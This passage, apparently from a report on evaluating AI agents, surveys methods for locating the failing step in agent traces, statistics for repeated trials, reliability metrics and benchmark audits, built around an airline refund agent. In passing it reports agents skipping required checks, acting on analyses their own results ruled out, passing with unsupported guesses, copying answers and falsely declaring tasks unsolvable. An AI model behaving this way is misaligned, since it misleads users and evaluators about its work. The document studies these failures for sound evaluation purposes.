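The labels were also part of the problem. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those 14 cases, the agents had tried several strategies in one run, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the 15 labels they considered certain and 7% of the rest. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because they came to suspect the labels by comparing them with models' answers. Even so, a method that made no mistakes would probably not score 100% on Who&When.

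*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find every error in a trace, not just those that affected the result. The benchmark has 148 traces in OpenTelemetry format from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. Annotators marked 841 errors and sorted them into types under three headings: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. About 42% were badly formatted output or ignored instructions. Some of these occurred partly because the researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors.

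The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for identifying both the location and type of an error, with 18% on the research traces and 5% on the bug-fixing ones. It scored 55% for location alone on the research traces. Length was a serious obstacle, since the average bug-fixing trace had more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process the full traces. Pakhomov and Nijkamp still cited about 11% as the best result in September 2026, but they were repeating the 2025 figure, which is a poor guide to what current models can do.

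AgentRx gives a judge a list of rule violations to read with the trace. A model generates rules that each step should satisfy, using the tool descriptions, any written policy and the trace so far. Code or another model call then checks each rule. In one shop conversation, the agent told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that counted the options in the tool's reply, and the count was not 11.

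Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs. The table shows how often GPT-5 picked the labelled step:

| Source of the traces | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, for incidents in cloud services | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| A mixture of multi-agent systems | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| τ-bench shop tasks | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

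Accuracy depends heavily on trace length. The gains from AgentRx are slightly overstated because Barke and colleagues tried several versions on the same traces, and the last column shows the best one for each source. For Flash, that version used only a checklist of failure types and none of the generated rules. The Magentic-One runs come from Who&When, but Barke and colleagues relabelled them under their own definition, so the 36.4% is not directly comparable with the 24% from the improved prompt.

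A list of violations can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based the rest of its plan on that assumption. AgentRx chose step 51, where a safety filter blocked a request, long after the mistake. Models that read the trace without such a list make similar errors. In a trace where the real fault was a badly worded web search, GPT-4o chose a later step that contained the words "file not found".

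*VERSE* (2026), a study of failed coding-agent runs, finds that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it. The airline could therefore use such readings to learn that many of its failures involve skipped checks. A model's answer about a single run is plausible but still needs testing.

### Comparing many runs of the same task

Repeated runs provide evidence that a single trace can't. If an action keeps appearing in failed runs and seldom appears in successful ones, it deserves suspicion. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, borrow this idea from software debugging, where programmers look for lines of code that run mostly in failed tests. Their system, FAMAS, works as follows:

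1. It runs the failed task another 20 times.
2. A language model turns each log into a list of actions with their results, and groups entries that mean the same thing.
3. For each action, the software counts *F*, the failed runs that contain it, *U*, the failed runs that don't, and *S*, the successful runs that contain it.
4. It scores every action and picks the highest.

The core of the score is a standard debugging formula:

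*K* = ½ × ( *F* / (*F* + *U*) + *F* / (*F* + *S*) )

*K* is 1 for an action that appears in every failed run and no successful one. FAMAS discounts repetition here, so a run that contains the action *f* times adds 0.9^(*f*−1) to the count instead of 1. It then multiplies *K* by three more factors:

score = *K* × *α* × (1 + *β*) × (1 + *γ*)

The first factor, *α*, is 1 + log(*f*) / log(1/0.9), where *f* is the number of times the action occurs in the original failed run. *β* is the action's share of all the agent's actions across all runs, and *γ* is the share of the agent's runs that contain the action.

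Suppose the airline reruns the refund request four times on a test copy of its database, with the two-day-old ticket. Two reruns fail after one lookup, a cancellation and a refund. Two succeed after one lookup and a policy check. Including the original run, there are three failures, two successes and 14 tool calls.

| | `get_booking` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 2.9 | 3 |
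| *U* | 0 | 0 |
| *S* | 2 | 0 |
| *K* | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| *α* | 7.58 | 1 |
| *β* | 6/14 = 0.43 | 3/14 = 0.21 |
| *γ* | 5/5 = 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Score | 17.2 | 1.9 |

*K* alone sensibly ranks the refund above the lookup. The full formula reverses the order, mainly because the agent looked up the booking twice in the original run and *α* greatly raises the scores of repeated steps. `cancel_booking` gets the same score as `issue_refund` because the two always occur together, and no formula based on these counts could separate them. The best clue in the data is that `check_policy` appears in both successes and none of the failures. FAMAS can't select `check_policy` because it selects only from steps in the failed run.

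On Who&When, the added factors in FAMAS raised step accuracy from 24.1% to 41.4% on the Magentic-One runs, where agents often repeat the same bad search, and from 19.8% to 23.8% on the generated systems. Overall, FAMAS found the labelled step in 29.35% of cases and the responsible agent in 57.61%. Each diagnosis took about 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent rerunning the task and processing the logs.

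Even a correct count shows only that an action is associated with failure. An agent that misreads a page early may spend the rest of its run retrying searches, so retries can be common in failed runs even though they didn't cause the failures. To find out whether an action affects the outcome, someone has to change it and see whether the outcome changes.

### Changing a step and running on from there

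For the refund, the developers would restore the conversation and the test database to their state just before step 3. They would replace the request for `cancel_booking` with one for `check_policy`, let the agent continue by itself and grade the result. If the edited run ends correctly and unedited ones don't, the developers have evidence that changing this step changes the result.

A change that repairs a failed task need not identify a unique cause. A line in the prompt about checking the policy might work just as well, and Ma and colleagues found failed tasks that several different changes could each repair. They therefore judge their system, DoVer, by whether its changes work, not by whether it names the labelled step. DoVer splits a trace wherever the agents made a new plan, asks a model for the likely mistake in each part, and edits the plan or instruction at that point. It then reruns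 the agents from there three times. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress.

DoVer tested 99 diagnoses on the Who&When research questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It validated 16, partially validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not or could not follow the new instruction. In one case, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. One of the refuted diagnoses was that the web agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing.

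In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use reruns to produce labels in bulk. For each failed run, a model proposes a correction to the first step and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a run succeeds. The last step corrected is labelled as the cause of the failure. The researchers also corrupt single steps in successful runs and keep the cases that then fail. A small model trained on more than 2,000 traces labelled in these ways beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

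The labels may be wrong because the model that writes the corrections can see the right answer to the task. It is told not to reveal the full solution, but a hint at a step that didn't cause the failure could still make the run succeed. In the refund case, if the model replaced the second lookup with a policy check, the search would stop at step 2 at the latest and label the harmless lookup as the cause of the failure.

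### When the same run ends differently

Agents vary from run to run, so a different result after a change may not be caused by that change. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Repair or Resample?*. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failures. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. The model ran at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible.

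If a successful run often fails when repeated, a failure after AgenTracer corrupts it is weak evidence that the corruption was the cause. As a precaution, VERSE replays each successful trace once before corrupting it and requires it to succeed again.

Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to hold the earlier part of a run fixed. It records every exchange with a model or a tool. For a replay, it restarts the system and uses the recording to answer each request that exactly matches the original. From the chosen step onward, the models and tools respond live. Replaying runs this way reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when the whole task was rerun. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the recording covered two or three steps, as it did in most cases, and about 26 points when it covered nine or more.

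SymTrace can't control what happens after that point. In one task, three replays with identical beginnings gave three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one for coming too soon after others.

The researchers then compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
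| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.90% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice on the symptom | 1 | 20.15% |

The random-step control shows that restarting partway through is not enough to explain the 20%. As Luan and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the effect of the choice of step from that of the advice, because only the last method had both. Giving the same kind of advice at a random step would have helped separate them.

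A rerun can even succeed without fixing anything. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they couldn't extract the weather data. A full rerun produced an answer of 30%, which the grader accepted even though the response included a note that it relied on general historical patterns.

### Repeating the rerun from the same point

To account for chance, one can rerun the agent many times from the same point, both with and without the change, and compare the success rates. DoVer's rule doesn't include this comparison. If unedited runs from some point succeed 30% of the time, a useless edit will still produce at least two successes in three about 22% of the time and count as validated. AgenTracer's search is more vulnerable to chance because it tries correcting each step once and stops at the first success. Suppose a failed run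 has 20 steps, none of the corrections has any effect, and each rerun has a 5% chance of succeeding anyway. The search will still label some step as decisive 64% of the time.

For the refund, the developers might run the agent 20 times from just before step 3 with no edit, and 20 times with the policy check in place. If 4 of the unedited runs and 18 of the edited ones end correctly, the difference is 70 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 22 points. With only three runs of each, a difference between one success and two could easily be due to chance.

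*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent choose again at the suspected step, rather than inserting a correct action, and measures how the spread of results shifts. This shows whether the original choice was worse than what the agent usually does there. If the agent skips the policy check every time, choosing again won't change the results, but inserting the check would. The system's validation so far uses synthetic cases with known answers.

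Developers can also estimate the chance of success at many points along a failed run and look for a sharp drop. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this for coding agents. In one 47-step attempt to fix a bug in the software library scikit-learn, the estimated chance was 100% at the start and fell sharply at step 19, so that step is a good place to look. In a 75-step attempt to fix a different bug, it also started at 100% but fell gradually, so no single step accounts for the failure. In a third attempt, the estimated chance was only 12% before the agent had done anything. If the airline's agent started that low on a type of request, the developers would do better to look at its prompt, tools or model than to search for a bad step.

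## Repeated runs and deliberate disturbances

A single successful trace is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. The airline's agent could handle one refund correctly even if it fails nine times in ten. To estimate reliability, evaluators repeat a task under the same conditions and count the successes. They can also disturb the conditions, for example by making a tool fail or rewording the request, and measure how far the success rate drops.

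### Estimating success over several trials

Evaluators summarise repeated trials with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. pass@k suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt. For example, a programmer can run an agent five times and keep the patch that passes the tests. pass^k is closer to what the airline needs, because it can't choose among several attempts at a refund.

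If every trial succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For an agent with p = 0.8, pass@8 is nearly 100% and pass^8 is 16.8%.

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to work from c successes in n trials. The usual estimators are:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The pass^k formula takes every group of k trials from the n the evaluator ran and gives the share of groups that contain only successes. Both estimators are unbiased, so over many repetitions of the whole experiment, the average of each approaches its true value.

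A single experiment can still be a long way off. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 80% makes ten trials, and the evaluator estimates pass^8:

| Successes in 10 trials | How often this happens | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |

There are 45 ways to choose eight trials from the ten. If eight trials succeeded, only one of those choices leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Nine successes give 20%, and ten give 100%. Over many experiments, the estimates average the correct 16.8%, but their standard deviation is 30 percentage points, and about six experiments in ten give 2.2% or less. Even with 100 trials, the standard deviation would be about 7 points.

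Such an estimate is easy to mistake for a fact about the agent. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a PayPal system that tests agents on simulated customers with different personalities. The paper uses the same example of eight successes in ten and concludes that the chance of eight users in a row all having a good experience is only 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate is the observed 80%, that chance is 16.8%.

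Agarwal and colleagues' results show how much one trial can matter. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of task and personality. On the task of checking whether a payment could be refunded, estimates of pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 across personalities. Those figures correspond to 14 and 15 successes in 16 trials, so one extra success doubled the estimate. The reruns were still worth doing, because model judges had first graded one run of each combination, and every run of this task had passed.

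Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that raising the observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate that is biased upwards, because lucky results raise it more than unlucky ones lower it. This shortcut turns eight successes in ten into 16.8%, and for the agent in the table it would give 28.7% on average. The better remedy is to run many more than k trials.

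### When tasks differ in difficulty

A benchmark contains many tasks, and an agent finds some harder than others. Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, set out how this affects the uncertainty of the average success rate. Suppose there are M tasks with N trials each, and the agent's success probability on a given task is ρ. The variance of the measured average is:

Var = ( τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N ) / M

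Here τ² is the variance of ρ across tasks, and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is the average variance of a single trial's result. Running more trials per task reduces only the part that comes from chance within a task, while adding tasks reduces both parts.

Take 50 tasks, of which the agent succeeds on half with probability 0.9 and on the other half with probability 0.5. The average is 0.7. Every task lies 0.2 away from it, so τ² is 0.04, and the average of ρ(1 − ρ) is (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured average tends to fall from the true one:

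| Trials per task | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √((0.04 + 0.17) / 50) | 6.5 points |
| 10 | √((0.04 + 0.017) / 50) | 3.4 points |
| no limit | √(0.04 / 50) | 2.8 points |

The error never drops below 2.8 points because the 50 tasks are only a sample of what customers might ask. An evaluator interested only in those 50 tasks can leave out τ². The error is then 5.8 points with one trial per task and 1.8 with ten, and more trials reduce it further toward zero.

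The airline wants to know how the agent will handle requests it hasn't seen yet. If the airline can do 500 runs, running 500 different tasks once each gives a standard error of about 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 tasks run ten times each. But single runs can't show whether the agent would succeed on the same request again, so the airline also needs to repeat some tasks.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent makes an average look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each. Counting the 400 runs as if they came from 400 tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

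Differences in success rate between tasks also affect pass^k. In the example with 50 tasks, pass^5 is 0.9⁵ = 59% for the easier half and 0.5⁵ = 3% for the harder half, which averages 31%. Using only the overall success rate of 70% would give 0.7⁵ = 17%. An evaluator therefore has to estimate pass^k for each task before averaging.

One measure can also change without the other when a model changes. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks, using 507 test tasks in five areas. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Over all the tasks, however, the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost unchanged. The estimates of pass^k rose, because training had mostly made the model more dependable at tasks it could already do some of the time.

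Even in banking support, where the model improved most, the measured success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops were probably due to chance, since about half of the changes in either direction were too small to distinguish from random variation.

### Twelve measures of reliability

pass^k counts only successes. Rabanser and colleagues turned their four parts of reliability into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, and measured them on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. From GAIA they took 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation or reading files. From τ-bench they used 26 airline tasks, having left out 24 that contained errors. Every model attempted every task five times under normal conditions.

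| Part | Metric | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome | average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between two runs, divided by the length of the longer one |
| | resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
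| Robustness | tool faults | success rate with faults divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| | environment | the same ratio, with data and tools in other formats |
| | wording | the same ratio, with reworded requests |
| Predictability | calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | discrimination | how often a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
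| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | compliance | share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

Outcome consistency is designed to measure whether an agent gets the same result each time it runs a task, regardless of whether that result is success or failure. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Of the two agents described earlier that each handled 90 of 100 refund requests correctly, the one that always fails on group bookings scores 1. The one that fails at random would score about 0.64 if the airline ran each request many times. With only five runs, the metric somewhat overstates consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2, although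 its score should be 0.

The action metrics compare the paths that runs take. Suppose one refund run looks up the booking and then checks the policy, another does these steps in reverse order, and both then cancel and refund. The metric for the mix of actions gives 1 because the mix is identical. The order metric gives 0.5 because turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements in four calls. Neither run is worse for the customer. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths can be useful and suggest leaving out the action metrics in those cases.

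To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

This score partly depends on accuracy, although it is meant to be separate. An agent that always states its own average success rate as its confidence gives no indication of which runs will fail, yet its Brier score is 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A more accurate agent can therefore do better on this part of the score without being better at recognising its own failures.

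GPT-4o checked each trace against rules such as verifying the customer's identity and refunding the right amount, and rated the severity of any violations. The safety score falls as violations become more frequent or more severe. If 10% of tasks contain a violation and the average severity is 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

### Breaking tools and rewording requests

To test robustness to tool faults, software intercepted the agents' tool calls and selected 20% of them for a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a message that the agent had sent too many requests. In the published pseudocode, the software makes up to three attempts to recover before the agent sees anything, and these succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. About 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls would meet at least one fault in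 roughly a fifth of its runs.

The pseudocode also leaves out the fault that would worry the airline most, where a real system makes the payment just before the connection drops. An agent that saw the timeout and tried again would then refund the customer twice. In the pseudocode, the tool never runs when there is a timeout, so trying again is safe. To test for double refunds, the airline would have to let the refund tool run on a test database and hide the result from the agent.

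For the environment metric, the researchers changed the form of the data without changing its meaning. In one example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

GPT-4o wrote five new versions of every request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. These versions are meant to keep the meaning, but they sometimes change how hard the task is. One original question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording names Paris instead, which removes most of the reasoning. A person should read a sample of the rewordings before anyone relies on the scores.

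Most models kept nearly all of their normal success rate under tool faults and changed formats. Rewording the questions made more difference, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to search for something else. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures better than rephrased questions. Rewording may have had a larger effect partly because it affected every run in its test, while only a minority of runs encountered faults.

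### Reliability and accuracy over two years

The study's main finding is that reliability rose less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, success rates increased steadily on both benchmarks, but the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose a similar mix of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Rule violations were rarer in recent models, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

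Stated confidence became more realistic on average, especially in Claude models, but it was much less useful for spotting individual failures. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at giving lower confidence to the tasks they failed. On the airline tasks, discarding low-confidence runs made little difference to the success rate of the rest, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it helped modestly.

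The comparison between reliability and accuracy needs some care because the two scores measure different things on different scales. Robustness to faults and to changed formats was already close to 1 for most models, so these two metrics, which together make up two-ninths of the overall score, had almost no room to rise. The low outcome consistency is firmer evidence because it comes directly from repeating the same tasks.

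The researchers list several limitations. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in only one scaffold per benchmark. The safety scores depend on a model judge, and other people could reasonably choose different metrics or weights. The researchers ran models at temperature zero where they could, to limit randomness, but warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Providers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their default temperatures. The consistency scores of reasoning models are therefore not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

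A more basic objection is that all this measurement will become redundant. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be well calibrated by always claiming certainty. If accuracy keeps improving, reliability should improve with it.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are well short of that, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, like the airline's two agents. The group's point about robustness is stronger because it applies even to a perfect score. An agent that passes every task in the benchmark's own wording may still fail when a customer words the request differently.

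The objection is partly valid for consistency, because an agent's results have less room to vary as its success rate approaches 100%. But an airline with 10,000 requests a day would still have 100 failures a day at a 99% success rate, and it would want to know whether they were all group bookings.

### Repeated runs of desktop tasks

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) investigated why an agent that has solved a task once fails on the next attempt. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software. In ten runs of each task, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%, so its result varied between runs on about 42% of tasks.

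They then altered one thing at a time and ran each task three times. The table gives pass^1, which is the ordinary success rate, followed by pass^3:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 57.6%, 45.4% | 70.2%, 61.2% | 50.8%, 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 56.1%, 41.6% | 67.5%, 55.7% | 51.6%, 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1%, 57.6% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 55.5%, 38.2% |
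| Up to five retries, without an explanation | 64.5%, 55.7% | 73.2%, 66.8% | 62.3%, 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with feedback | 73.0%, 63.2% | 77.4%, 70.6% | 72.7%, 63.4% |

If GPT-5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^3 on the original tasks would have been 0.576³, or 19%. It was actually 45.4%, so the failures were concentrated on particular tasks, as in the example with an easy half and a hard half.

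Cosmetic changes that left the tasks themselves the same reduced pass^3 by a statistically significant 5.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clearer instructions helped all three models, but these gains overstate what a customer could achieve by writing more carefully. The researchers based the clarifications on the benchmark's grading code, so some of the improvement must come from telling the agent what that code checks. The feedback on retries drew on the same kind of information.

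Removing randomness from the model did not reliably improve consistency. The researchers set the temperature to zero for three smaller models and also removed the small numerical differences that arise when a server handles several requests together. pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. In every case pass^3 stayed well below the ordinary success rate, so the agents still sometimes failed tasks they had solved in other runs.

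Plans based on earlier runs also had mixed effects. With the clearer instructions as the baseline, two rounds of such plans raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1% but lowered Claude's from 67.3% to 66.2%. The plans benefited from the researchers' knowledge of which earlier runs had actually succeeded, which a company working from live traces often wouldn't have.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared results task by task to decide whether a change had helped. They counted a task as reliable if all three runs succeeded, and recorded how many tasks became reliable (b) and how many stopped being reliable (c). The statistic in McNemar's test is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

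The airline can use this test to compare its two prompts, which passed 45 and 47 cases. If the new prompt fixed five cases and broke three, the result is 2² / 8 = 0.5, so the airline has no good evidence that the new prompt is better. It can still read the traces of the three newly broken cases.

### Mistakes that happen every time

Newer models still have this problem. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 97 tasks in industrial quality control. Each task is a chain of statistical analyses in which an early result determines whether a later analysis is valid. For example, the agent should calculate how well a machine meets its specification only if a control chart shows that the machine's output is stable. Otherwise, the agent should stop or switch to another analysis.

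Each model attempted each task three times. Each completed between 23% and 37% of the tasks at least once, and between 10% and 29% all three times (pass^3). On the 18 tasks that required switching to another analysis, pass^3 was zero for 11 of the 13 models, and the best model completed only two tasks in all three attempts.

Most of these failures were systematic. Peng and colleagues built many of the decision points in pairs, with data that allowed the next step in one version and ruled it out in the other. On first attempts, the agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should not have. In 174 cases, an agent correctly reported a warning result and then ran the analysis it ruled out.

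The agent fails such a task on every run, so it would score high on outcome consistency. The test exposes the fault only because it includes cases where the right action is to stop.

The scoring is strict because a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent's report doesn't use it. Human experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the models were more lenient. They estimated that the reports acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or switched (range 31% to 61%), which is still far too often for unsupervised work.

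Changing the instructions had large effects on some models and almost none on others. When the prompt said that a justified stop would count as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions to stop or switch rose from 23% to 79%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's stayed at 23%. However, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. In a follow-up on 32 tasks, a paraphrase of the instruction had an effect of nearly the same size on GPT-6 Astra as the original wording, so the instruction's meaning seems to have mattered more than its phrasing.

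### What a clean record allows

Suppose the airline runs its agent n times and sees no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, and so is the standard error under the usual formula. Milletarì and Kundu note that this doesn't show that the agent always succeeds. An agent with a modest failure rate would also often produce a short run of successes.

To see how large the failure rate could be, call it q. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which that probability falls to 5%:

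(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the limit is approximately q = 3/n. The table uses the exact equation:

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

(The limit of 3.6% given earlier for a judge with no false alarms in 100 clean runs comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

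The study of 15 models ran each task five times. An agent that succeeds in all five runs could still fail almost half the time on that task. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs with no dangerous failures. If one occurred, it would take about 474,000 runs in total to support the same limit.

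Completing 300,000 refund runs is manageable, since at nine seconds each they would take about a month one after another and much less in parallel. Grading them is harder, because the formula assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n runs with no recorded failures is 3.75/n instead of 3/n, and the airline would need 375,000 runs.

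The runs must also be independent. Suppose the airline runs 50 requests 6,000 times each and sees no failures. It has good evidence about those 50 requests, but they are only a small sample of what customers might ask. The agent could fail every time on nearly 6% of the other requests, and a sample of 50 would still have a 5% chance of missing them all. Runs can also succeed for a shared reason, for instance because the payment system happened to work perfectly throughout the test.

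Finally, the test requests must be similar to real ones in kind and proportion. If every test customer is owed a full refund, even 300,000 runs without a failure give no evidence of how the agent handles customers who are owed nothing.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say they don't calculate this probability for agents because people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody has a fixed list of the requests an agent will receive, and the software around the agent keeps changing. An airline with one narrow refund service can define failure and list the likely requests better than most, but it would still have to start measuring again whenever it changed the model, the prompt or a tool in a way that could affect refunds.

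## Audits of benchmark traces

Repeating a task many times gives a more precise success rate, but the rate is still misleading if the task's answer key is wrong or the agent copied the answer from the internet. In an audit, researchers read existing traces to check whether the scores are valid. Because they don't change a step and rerun the agent, they can learn much more about what happened than about why it happened.

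### Three inferences from one score

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a company that deploys an agent because of its benchmark score makes three inferences, and that any of them can fail:

- From score to capability. A score is too high if the agent copied its answers, and too low if the test was broken. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.
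- From capability to usefulness. An agent may have the skill that a benchmark measures and still produce work that nobody wants. The research organisation METR found that software maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing.
- From capability to safe use. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting a branch of the project both score zero.

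Whether a problem belongs under the first or the second inference depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. For example, a score obtained under a tight token limit is a fair measure of how well an agent hacks within that limit, but a poor measure of how well it can hack in general.

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for audits:

1. Decide which inference to test, because this sets the standard of proof. A few confirmed cases can be enough to show that a rare disaster happens. A claim that some habit raises the success rate needs a judge whose misses and false alarms are both known.
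2. Check that the traces contain the necessary evidence. To decide whether an agent broke the rules, an auditor needs every instruction it received, and these may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider.
3. Validate the labels against human judgement, where possible on traces that played no part in writing the rubric.
4. Compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. Cheating that occurs almost only in failed runs doesn't inflate the score much. Auditors should not claim that a behaviour causes failure unless they have an experiment to support it.

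Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the traces, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. In their worked example, they look for refusals in hacking exercises. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were worded differently, so they had a language model sort each trace into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. On 400 labelled traces, the model's yes-or-no verdicts had an F1 score of 0.998.

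While reviewing these results, the team noticed that some models had abandoned a task by declaring it unsolvable, so it widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include such cases. The near-perfect score had therefore measured agreement with a definition that was too narrow. The team tested the revised scanner on the same validation set, which gives weaker evidence than testing on a fresh sample, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend.

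### Faults in the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, using traces from agents built on 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded and the more capable agents did relatively worse. A wrong answer key can produce this pattern, because an agent that follows the policy correctly then fails. Two model judges read the traces alongside the answer keys, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in half of the tasks:

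| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The expected answer cancels a booking that the policy says the agent can't cancel |
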